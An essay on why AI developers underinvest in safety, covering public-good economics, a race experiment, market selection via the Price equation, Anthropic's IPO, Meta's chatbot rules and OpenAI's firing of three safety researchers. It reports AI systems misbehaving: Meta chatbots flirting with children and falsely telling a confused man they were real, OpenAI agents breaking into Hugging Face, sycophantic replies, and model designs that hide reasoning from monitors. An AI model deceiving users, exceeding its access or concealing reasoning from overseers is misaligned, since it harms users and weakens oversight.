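Suppose five developers could each gain 4 from a new interpretability method that costs 10 to develop. The method is worth 20 in total, so someone should develop it, but no company will spend 10 to gain 4. If four of them share the cost, paying 2.5 each, the fifth gets the method for nothing, so each developer would rather let the others pay. Economists call the method a public good because one developer's use of it doesn't use it up and it is hard to keep others from using it.

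Rivalry can make the problem worse than it is for ordinary public goods. If the method also helps competitors finish their products sooner, the developer loses some of its lead by publishing it. If each of the four rivals gains an advantage that reduces the method's value to the developer by 0.5, the method is worth only 2 to the company that paid for it. The developer could keep the method secret, but then four companies would go on building models without it, and a disaster at any of them might harm the developer too. This shared danger gives companies a reason to publish safety research they already have, but a weaker reason to pay for it in the first place, because each would still prefer that another company did.

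This theory predicts some safety research, but too little. A large developer would still gain from paying 10 for a method worth 12 to it, even if everyone else used the method free. Publishing can also improve a company's reputation and attract researchers. The shortfall should be smallest for research that makes the company's own product more useful, and largest for research on dangers that all developers face equally. Basic interpretability and work on controlling future models often fall into the second group, which matches the complaints at OpenAI that work on future systems was short of computing power.

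Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, is more hopeful about sharing, arguing that joint investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part, and that suitable rules could then make cooperating a better choice than defecting. In the example, one such rule would give the method only to companies that help pay for it. If all five paid 2 each, a company that refused would save 2 and lose 4. However, enforcing the rule would mean withholding safety research from a company that might cause a disaster, so companies may not believe the threat when it matters most.

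Companies can also learn about safety by watching what happens when others release a product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that this can lead firms to wait too long, because each prefers to let a rival release first. A company that waits for a competitor to find the dangers spends little on safety itself. Under other conditions, the paper shows, the advantage of being first produces a race to the bottom in which firms deploy too early. This is more likely when the firms' technologies are more closely related.

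### Where competition raises safety spending

If customers notice a fault and blame the company that sold the product, competition gives the company a reason to fix it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses. In its example, these businesses are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such errors would hurt the agency, for example by damaging its reputation, and it can reduce them by paying for further safety training.

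Tsoy found that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry, because an agency with fewer errors has lower costs and can take business from the others. Competition also limits this effect by reducing profits, and so the amount each agency can gain by investing. Still, in the model, competition usually discourages an agency from neglecting safety.

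The company that supplies the model has weaker incentives. Its safety work benefits all the agencies, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates with each one. Suppose extra training would cost the company 60 and save each of ten agencies 10. The training is worth 100 to the agencies in total, but if the company can recover only half of that in higher fees, it would earn 50, which is less than the cost, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be willing to pay for the training together, but each negotiates alone. This is the same public-good problem, except that the work benefits customers instead of rivals.

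The provider doesn't always underinvest. With enough customers, the return on its safety work can grow so large that the agencies no longer need to do any of their own. A legal minimum standard would raise safety spending in the model, but one that was too strict could make AI unprofitable and slow its adoption.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, assumes that safety training doesn't make a model less useful, and includes only one provider in his main analysis. His results therefore can't show whether competition between OpenAI and Anthropic would make either of them safer. But they suggest why a company might work hard to stop embarrassing errors while neglecting research on long-term dangers. Sycophancy harms users, but many of them prefer it in the short term, so a company may lose customers by fixing it.

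### How people behaved in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to a rival. Participants recruited online raced in pairs, each playing a technology company. In each round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

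The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points earned along the way. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

The study supported neither of the main predictions the researchers had registered beforehand. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't significantly predict their choices either.

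The payoffs make the first result less surprising. If both players choose Safe in every round of a nine-round race, each gets 9 points for the rounds and 50 for half the prize, or 59 in total. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and finishes with 110.4 points, provided there is no setback. Allowing for the risk of a setback, the expected payoff is about 103 points when the maximum risk is 60% and 99 when it is 90%. A single Unsafe choice is therefore very tempting in both versions, as long as the rival doesn't respond.

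After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Their main regression covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe right after their opponent did. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 for a participant who had just played Safe and was level in the race.

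The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

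These patterns were found after the fact and need to be tested again. The experiment also had no version without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas models of AI races are mostly about harm to everyone. And people playing online for points may not behave like executives with investors and safety staff. Still, many participants seem to have adjusted their caution to match their rival's last move, which looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma.

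Language models can't easily replace the missing human evidence. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play versions of the same game. The models differed widely in how they responded to opponents and to their position in the race, and some choices changed when the researchers described the same rules differently. Models that could recall the rules sometimes failed to keep track of the score, so an unsafe move might have been an arithmetic mistake rather than a response to competition.

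## Whether markets favour less careful firms

Players in a simulated race can watch their opponent and respond. But safety work can also lose ground when firms don't respond to each other, as cleaning did on the street of ten lunch stalls. This can happen if careful firms grow more slowly than careless ones.

### Selection without intent

The economist Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive by making profits, whatever their reasons for acting as they do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving. They look as if they planned ahead, but they were just lucky. If the petrol stations move to a different road, the traffic pattern changes too, although no traveller has changed course.

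Selection among firms limits what interviews can establish. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that they haven't changed their workforce. The firms that already used little labour now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Similarly, an AI executive could truthfully say that competition had never affected her safety budget, even though it had lowered average safety spending across the industry.

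Selection matters more when firms find it hard to change. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Hannan and Freeman proposed an alternative to the prevailing view that organisations adapt to their surroundings. They thought strong inertia kept many organisations from changing, so researchers should also study which ones survive. According to *Organizational Ecology*, the theory that grew out of their work associates good performance with inertia rather than change. A review by Singh (1990) found that tests of selection had become one of the field's two main kinds of research. Researchers later gave more weight to changes that existing organisations make. AcaWiki's *The population ecology of organizations* points to a tension with later work by DiMaggio and Powell, who started from the similarity among organisations. If firms mostly copy one another, there are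 fewer differences between them for selection to act on.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, modelled selection among research labs that differ in how hard they work to avoid false results. More effort means fewer errors but also fewer studies, and journals prefer positive findings, which appear to confirm a hypothesis. Periodically, an old lab closes and a lab with many publications produces a new one, which inherits its methods with small random changes. Over the generations, effort declines and false findings spread, even though nobody cheats or plans anything. The decline slows but doesn't stop when labs repeat one another's studies and penalise those whose results fail to replicate.

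The careless labs do so well because they publish more positive findings. Suppose, for example, that one hypothesis in ten is true and every lab detects 80% of the true ones. A careful lab tests 40 hypotheses a year and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, so it publishes about five positive findings, two of them wrong. A careless lab tests 80 and wrongly confirms half of the false ones, so it publishes about 42, 36 of them wrong. If new labs copy the methods of whichever lab publishes most, they will copy the careless one.

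Selection can favour either careful or careless methods, depending on what the environment rewards. In the model from *The natural selection of good science* (2020), labs can also spend effort on theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Careful methods can then spread.

Markets can select against safety work only if AI developers differ in how much of it they do. Those differences have to last long enough to affect the firms' growth, and the firms that do less have to grow faster as a result. If every developer spent 5% of its budget on safety, the industry as a whole would also spend 5%, no matter which firms grew.

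### The Price equation

George Price, a population geneticist, published an equation in 1970 that separates selection from adaptation. For each firm, let z be the percentage of its budget that it spends on safety, Δz the change in that percentage over some period, and w its growth factor, so that w = 2 means the firm doubled in size. Weight each firm by its size at the start. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

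where w̄ is the average growth factor and E means "the average of". The first term is selection. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w times z minus the product of their separate averages, and it is negative when firms that spend more on safety tend to grow less. The second term is adaptation, the average of the firms' own changes, in which a firm that grew more counts for more.

The equation follows from how weighted averages work. At the end of the period, each firm counts w/w̄ times as much as it did at the start, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average, E(z), gives the equation's two terms.

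Suppose three firms start with equal budgets of 100:

| Firm | Safety share at start | Growth factor | Safety share at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 9% |
| B | 6% | 1.5 | 5% |
| C | 2% | 2 | 2% |

The average safety share (z) at the start is 6%, and the average growth factor (w) is 1.5. The average of w times z is (10 + 9 + 4)/3, or 7.67, so the covariance is 7.67 − (1.5 × 6) = −1.33. Dividing by 1.5 gives a selection effect of −0.89 points. Firms A and B each cut their safety share by one point, so the average change weighted by growth is (−1 − 1.5 + 0)/3, or −0.83. Dividing by 1.5 gives an adaptation effect of −0.56 points. Together, the two effects lower the average safety share by 1.44 points, to about 4.6%, and selection accounts for roughly three fifths of the fall.

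With the growth factors reversed, A doubles and C stands still. If A and B make the same cuts, selection adds 0.89 points and adaptation removes 0.78, so the average rises only slightly, to 6.1%. The cuts lower the average more than before because A, the most careful firm, is now the largest, and its one-point cut carries more weight.

Total spending on safety rises in both cases, from 18 to 20.5 in the first and to 27.5 in the second, because the industry has grown. Safety research can therefore grow even when markets favour less careful firms.

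The covariance also can't show why a firm grew. If C doubled because it had the best coding tool, the selection term would still be −0.89, even though C's low spending on safety didn't contribute to its growth. No one can calculate either term for the real industry, because the large developers don't publish what they spend on safety. The available evidence covers how money, customers and staff reach some firms rather than others.

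### Capital

In Alchian's account, the firms that survive are those that make profits, but an AI developer can lose money for years if investors keep funding it. Careful firms would be at a disadvantage if those investors rewarded speed and gave little credit for care. Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that lacked similar constraints, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so delaying a new model by a few months could be expensive.

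Yet Anthropic's reputation for caution evidently did not deter investors. Its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company had already raised $141.1 billion by June and still had most of it.

It is less clear that investors were paying for caution. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi read the filing as downplaying both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow development only if the whole industry slowed too. It also told investors that it would lose to competitors unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Investors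 who believed all this were backing a company that intended to keep up with its fastest competitors.

Outside shareholders can't simply vote to make Anthropic develop AI faster. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. But outside shareholders can sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares.

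The co-founders can also dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders supports them. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' control in a dispute over holding back a model for extra tests.

Spending commitments take away the slack a company gains by raising money. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Much of this is due whether or not customers buy its products. A company with such bills needs rapid growth and will find a long pause hard to afford. However, Anthropic chose to sign these contracts, so if it later says that it can't afford to wait, its own choices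 will be part of the reason.

### Customers

Customers can favour a careful firm only if they can tell that it is careful and benefit from that care. A business can try a model on its own work for a month, measure the errors and write penalties into the contract. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend can't test the reply this way, and people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the replies that flattered them. Selling to businesses should therefore reward accuracy more than competing for consumers' attention does, and reward flattery less.

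But business customers care about safety mostly to avoid their own losses. A bank will pay to stop a chatbot from revealing account details, but it has little reason to pay for research on whether a future model might deceive its developers, since the benefit would go mainly to other people. Competition for business customers could also make models more dangerous as well as more reliable, because businesses want models that can work for hours without supervision. Anthropic warned in its filing that systems acting with less human oversight could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported.

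Companies that sell to businesses also depend on engagement. For every $100 Anthropic's customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was spending about $900 by September 2026, even after accounting for those who left or cut back, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Like return visits to ChatGPT, this figure measures how much people use the product. It is a better sign that the product helps them, because they pay to use it, but it doesn't measure harm to third parties.

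Anthropic also has a commercial reason to please individual users, the same people who reward flattery, even if most of its income comes from their employers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* noted that the company called these users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home urge their employers to buy it.

A few large customers can also pressure a supplier. Two clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and either could press for better testing or for faster releases. A supplier that refuses a customer on safety grounds can lose more than that customer's contract. After Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products, and the company has had to go into its stock market listing with a federal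 court fight under way, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* pointed out.

### Staff who join, leave and rise

When a safety researcher moves from one developer to another, as Jan Leike did from OpenAI to Anthropic, the industry has as many safety researchers as before. But the two firms become less alike, so it matters more which of them grows.

Suppose two labs each have 1,000 staff, including 100 who work on safety, and 50 of the first lab's safety staff move to the second. The industry's safety share is still 10%. If the first lab then doubles in size while the second grows by half, and each keeps its new proportion of safety staff, the industry's share falls to 9.4%. If the second lab doubles instead and the first grows by half, the share rises to 10.6%. Without the moves, it would have stayed at 10% in both cases. On these assumptions, safety researchers who leave a careless company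 for a careful one raise the industry's safety share only if the careful company then grows faster.

A researcher who objects to a launch has fewer allies after others have left, and may leave too. These departures can change the average opinion inside a company even if nobody changes their mind. OpenAI's remaining staff, for example, probably include a smaller share of people willing to object after Zoë Hitzig's resignation and the dismissal of the three safety researchers.

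Promotion can have the same effect on managers. At a hypothetical company, 40% of the staff would delay a launch over a serious safety doubt. Each year the company promotes 5% of them and 10% of their colleagues, perhaps because launches look better than delays in a performance review. As a result, only 25% of the new managers would delay the launch. If the company promotes senior managers from that group at the same rates, the share falls to 14%. The executives might not understand why so few of their deputies share the junior staff's caution.

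No AI company has published promotion rates that would show whether this happens. The evidence is indirect. For example, one product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended heavily on shipping. Unlike the market, a promotion system has designers, who could count a well-founded delay as an achievement.

As a careful company grows, its new recruits can change it. Anthropic's early employees joined a small firm known for worrying about AI, but more recent ones arrived when its staff were about to become rich. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, November 2026) describes tension among committed believers in the mission, people hoping to profit from the share sale, and effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. It also reports a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that had helped to create it.

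Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, though the amounts surely vary widely. This wealth could weaken safety work, because employees lose money if a delay lowers the share price, or strengthen it, because they can afford to resign in protest. Anthropic has created a class of voting shares for employees, which it allocates almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity, according to thezvi. This gives more say to employees who pledge more. They might not use it to defend a delay, since a lower share price would also leave less for their charities.

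### What Anthropic's growth shows

Anthropic presents itself as the most safety-focused developer, so its growth is a natural test of the claim that careful firms do worse in the market. OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* gives its quarterly sales as reported by The Information. Anthropic's figures for the first two quarters in the table are calculated from its half-year revenue of $16.3 billion and its 145% growth from the first quarter to the second. The third comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

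| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |

Between the first and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of about 3.6 and OpenAI's by about 1.8. OpenAI had still earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic has since overtaken it. By the end of October, Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $81 billion, while estimates for OpenAI that autumn ranged from near $50 billion, in PYMNTS, to about $70 billion, in a comparison by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's lead is not secure, because OpenAI grew slightly faster in the third quarter alone, by 49% against 45%.

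Suppose that Anthropic spends 10% of its revenue on safety and OpenAI 5%, and that neither figure changes. Selection alone would then have raised the average for the two companies from 7.3% to 8.1% in six months. But if each had cut its safety spending by just under one percentage point of revenue over the same period, the average would not have risen.

In the reversed version of the three-firm example, the most careful firm grew fastest but also became less careful. Anthropic roughly fits this pattern. It has weakened its pledge to pause, so its growth may have spread a declining standard. It is also uncertain how much more careful Anthropic is than OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's latest grades put them only one step apart.

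Most explanations credit Anthropic's growth to its products and its choice of customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead largely to an early focus on business customers. Dan Niles, an investor quoted by Asianet Newsable, made the same point and added that OpenAI had concentrated on consumers who expect internet services to be free. According to survey figures in Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Claude handled 42% to 54% of businesses' coding work, compared with roughly 21% for OpenAI.

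The investment firm Inter Capital also claims that Anthropic's public-benefit status, trust and published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers check how a supplier governs itself. This is plausible, but the claim appears on a page about investing in Anthropic, and the firm gives no comparison that would separate the effect of safety from that of good coding tools. If buyers value care, Anthropic should have a larger lead in regulated industries than among similar customers elsewhere who use Claude for the same tasks.

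Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi attributed mainly to the quality of its models compared with OpenAI's. Users had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected growth to recover because Opus 5.5 was better. If he is right, customers' purchases depended much more on the models' performance than on the company's caution.

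Care and commercial success may still have a common cause. A company that is uneasy about competing for people's attention has a reason to sell to businesses instead, and selling to businesses turned out to be more lucrative. Anthropic would then resemble Alchian's travellers who happened to choose the road with petrol. If advertising to consumers becomes more profitable, the same unease could hold Anthropic back.

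The result of the test also depends on whether size means revenue or the amount of AI in use. Vinod Khosla, who has an obvious interest as an early OpenAI investor, told an interviewer to watch tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, rather than revenue. Open models, which anyone can download, processed more than half the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending there, as Yeni Şafak reported. Some developers of open models, including DeepSeek and Mistral, received an F from the Future of Life Institute. Selection may therefore have favoured the more careful companies when measured by revenue, but the less careful ones when measured by use.

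If Anthropic does spend noticeably more on safety than its rivals, its growth is good evidence that a developer can do so and still prosper. It is weak evidence that the market rewards such spending, and weaker still that it rewards safety work customers never notice, because a company with an excellent coding product can afford research that its customers wouldn't pay for.

### Whether there are enough firms for selection

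Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, they have competed for only a few years, and investors have kept most of them well funded. Biologists, by contrast, study selection in populations of thousands over many generations. With so few companies, a chance pattern can easily look like selection. If three firms differ in how careful they are, and their growth is unrelated to how careful they are, there is still a one in six chance that the least careful will grow fastest and the most careful slowest.

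Selection also can't take the average below the level of the least careful firm. In the three-firm example, the average could approach 2% as C came to dominate, but it could fall below 2% only if C cut its own spending or a less careful firm entered. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened commitments to pause unilaterally. Each changed its own policy, which is adaptation and could not have resulted from a shift in market share.

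There are three replies to this objection, but none fully answers it. The first is that the handful consists of survivors. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years of tossing once a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. We can learn from survivors only if we know how many started, and nobody has counted the cautious AI projects that never raised enough money to become well known. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and changed its structure to attract investors, which suggests that the need for capital eliminated at least one kind of organisation early. But OpenAI survived by changing, so its case shows adaptation as well as elimination.

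The second reply is that practices can spread even when firms don't fail. Alchian expected uncertain firms to copy whatever successful ones seemed to have in common, and he compared imitation to heredity. A developer might copy a rival's release schedule, its use of return visits as a target or its testing rules, and other firms can then copy that developer. There are far more practices than companies, so selection among practices can work faster. In the Price equation, this copying counts as adaptation because existing firms have changed. Firms can also copy practices that didn't contribute to a rival's success. A company that wants Anthropic's revenue might imitate its coding tools, its safety research or its large computing contracts without knowing which of them mattered.

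The third is that executives cut safety work because they expect their firms to lose business if they don't. This expectation can lead to cuts even if no firm actually shrinks, and it may be exaggerated. Executives at rival firms have some reason to doubt it, since Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, overtook OpenAI in revenue within a year.

The objection is mostly right about the years from 2024 to 2026. Selection may have influenced which organisations could raise billions, and it may be at work among staff, who number in the thousands, while there are only a few firms. But the best-documented losses for safety work at the leading developers happened inside companies that were growing. OpenAI's superalignment team ran short of chips because managers refused its requests, and executives approved replacing stronger pledges with weaker ones. An executive who copies a rival's faster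 schedule has also made a decision, and could first have asked whether that schedule caused the rival's growth.

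## The case for moral failure, and what structure leaves of blame

An executive can make a decision that harms people without being a bad or even careless person. To call the decision a moral failure, one has to show that she knew of the harm, had a workable alternative, and rejected it for a bad reason.

Knowledge has to include what an executive deliberately avoided finding out, or she could escape blame by never asking. Whether an alternative was workable depends on how much slack her company had. A bad reason is one that wouldn't justify the harm even if everything she believed about the situation were true. Wanting a more popular product is a good reason for most business decisions, but not for letting a chatbot flirt with children. An executive who honestly misjudges a risk has made a mistake, perhaps a negligent one, but she is less to blame than one who acts for a bad reason.

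The moral-failure explanation is strongest when people close to the decision argued against it. If colleagues with the same employer and rivals told the executive not to go ahead, it is harder to believe that most people in her place would have gone ahead too. Most people still might have, because colleagues whose job is safety don't have to answer for revenue as she does.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

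In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also banned describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so whoever wrote them had thought about where the limit should be. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Horwitz asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

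Yet Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, as had its chief ethicist. Some of them may not have read every example in its 200 pages. Better evidence of what the company knew emerged in January 2026 from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to chatbot companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

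Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) gives more of that report. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots with under-age personas. The global head of safety agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought the approach to sexualised companions was unwise and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for this. Outsiders had raised concerns too, including Edward Markey, a US senator, who wrote to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023.

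Staff had also proposed an alternative. One employee wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could turn the chatbots off, but that generative AI managers had refused, calling it a "Mark decision". Rewriting the rules was evidently easy, since Meta removed the worst passages within two weeks of a reporter's questions. Getting the chatbots to follow the new rules may have been harder, and Stone admitted enforcement had been inconsistent.

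The evidence about motive is weaker. In a companion article, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, current and former employees said the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said Zuckerberg had scolded managers for releasing the companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the companions boring. But according to a summary of a February 2024 meeting in the court filing, he wanted to avoid censorship and let adults have racier conversations. That motive is more respectable and a fair argument about adults, but it does little to justify romance with a 14-year-old.

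Stone said the state had cherry-picked its documents, and that even these showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users. The filing contained nothing that Zuckerberg had written himself, so the case against him personally depends on employees' accounts of what he wanted. The case against Meta as a company is strong because there is good evidence that it knew of the risks and had an alternative.

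Alison Lee, who used to work in Meta's Responsible AI division, offered a structural explanation of the same facts. She thought economic incentives had led the whole industry to blur the line between chatbots and human relationships, because people keep using a product that makes them feel seen and affirmed. She is probably right about the incentive. But Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, nearly all of it from advertising. The company could surely have survived without letting its chatbots have romantic conversations with children.

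Meta also left some harmful rules in place. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had been confused since a stroke, died in March 2025 after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real. When Horwitz published his reports that August, Meta still allowed its chatbots to carry on romances with adults and give them false information. Four months after the death, the same chatbot was still suggesting in-person dates. Meta knew about this danger once Horwitz asked about the death, if not before.

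### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang is much harder to judge, because the two sides disagree about the reason for it.

Current models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed designs that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and sent him a version without company secrets.

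On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was investigating a leak. According to Hindustan Times, security staff suspected Greenblatt was the source and asked the three researchers to unlock their phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

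The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them, none in writing. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says OpenAI fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was accused of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. All three deny leaking confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters.

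OpenAI said the researchers' breach went beyond what they had described in their open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR the researchers had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not say what they had done. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to keep models' reasoning readable, bring in outside auditors and let staff talk openly with other safety researchers.

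That agreement is weak evidence of good faith because, as thezvi pointed out, OpenAI would have expressed it either way. The company's silence about the details is also weak evidence of bad faith, since employers often keep such matters private. Korbak had earlier posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, which suggests the company tolerated open criticism. But it dismissed three prominent critics at the same hour for what they describe as different offences. One investigation might have uncovered several breaches, or OpenAI might have wanted to get rid of all three.

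The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with METR, but so far it has not. In October it announced it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Nobody outside OpenAI has published evidence that settles why it fired the three researchers.

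Two of the conditions for moral failure are fairly easy to meet here. OpenAI's leaders knew that losing the ability to see models' reasoning was dangerous, and they could have tried a formal warning or written clearer rules on contact with auditors, unless the undisclosed breach was very serious. But the third condition, a bad reason, remains unproved. It would help to know how OpenAI has treated product staff who handled information in the same way. Whatever the motive, the dismissals have done harm. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns.

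### How companies help to create the pressure

Companies spend a good deal of money trying to change regulation and competition, even though executives often describe both as outside their control. The best-documented example comes from Meta's advertising business rather than its AI work.

Internal documents obtained by Reuters show Meta's staff knew that verifying every advertiser's identity would reduce scams. They estimated that the checks would cost about $2 billion and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, which together come to about 6% of Meta's 2024 revenue. Google had adopted such checks at the start of the decade, and Meta could have introduced them in any country in less than six weeks. Policy staff planned to announce universal checks in early 2025, but Meta's leaders cancelled the plan, and the documents don't explain why. The company chose to verify all advertisers only where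 the law required it.

Meta also tried to prevent such laws. In its "playbook", Meta advised staff to approach regulators a year before an expected rule, offer voluntary checks and ask for time to let them work. After six months Meta would verify only new and risky advertisers, and if a rule came anyway, staff would ask for an extension. In Hong Kong, staff helped regulators draft a voluntary charter, and a lobbyist told colleagues that the final wording contained no new commitments. Staff also ran the searches that regulators were likely to run in Meta's public ad library, and deleted the scams they found. Removing those scams was good, but it also hid from regulators how many there were. Stone disputed that Meta's policy was to act only when forced.

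Taiwan threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit there, and it complied. Its systems then showed many of the advertisements blocked in Taiwan more often in other countries. Staff concluded that only worldwide checks would reduce scams instead of moving them, and The Pulitzer Prizes page shows that Meta had the power to introduce such checks.

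A manager at Meta could truthfully have said that the checks would cost the company money and that no law required them, but Meta's lobbyists were part of the reason no law did. Suppose a safety rule has a 60% chance of passing without a company's lobbying and a 40% chance with it. If the company lobbies and the rule fails, there is a one in three chance that the rule would have passed without the lobbying. The company can still cite the missing rule as an excuse, but it has to admit that it tried to stop the rule from passing.

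### The excuses and what they assume

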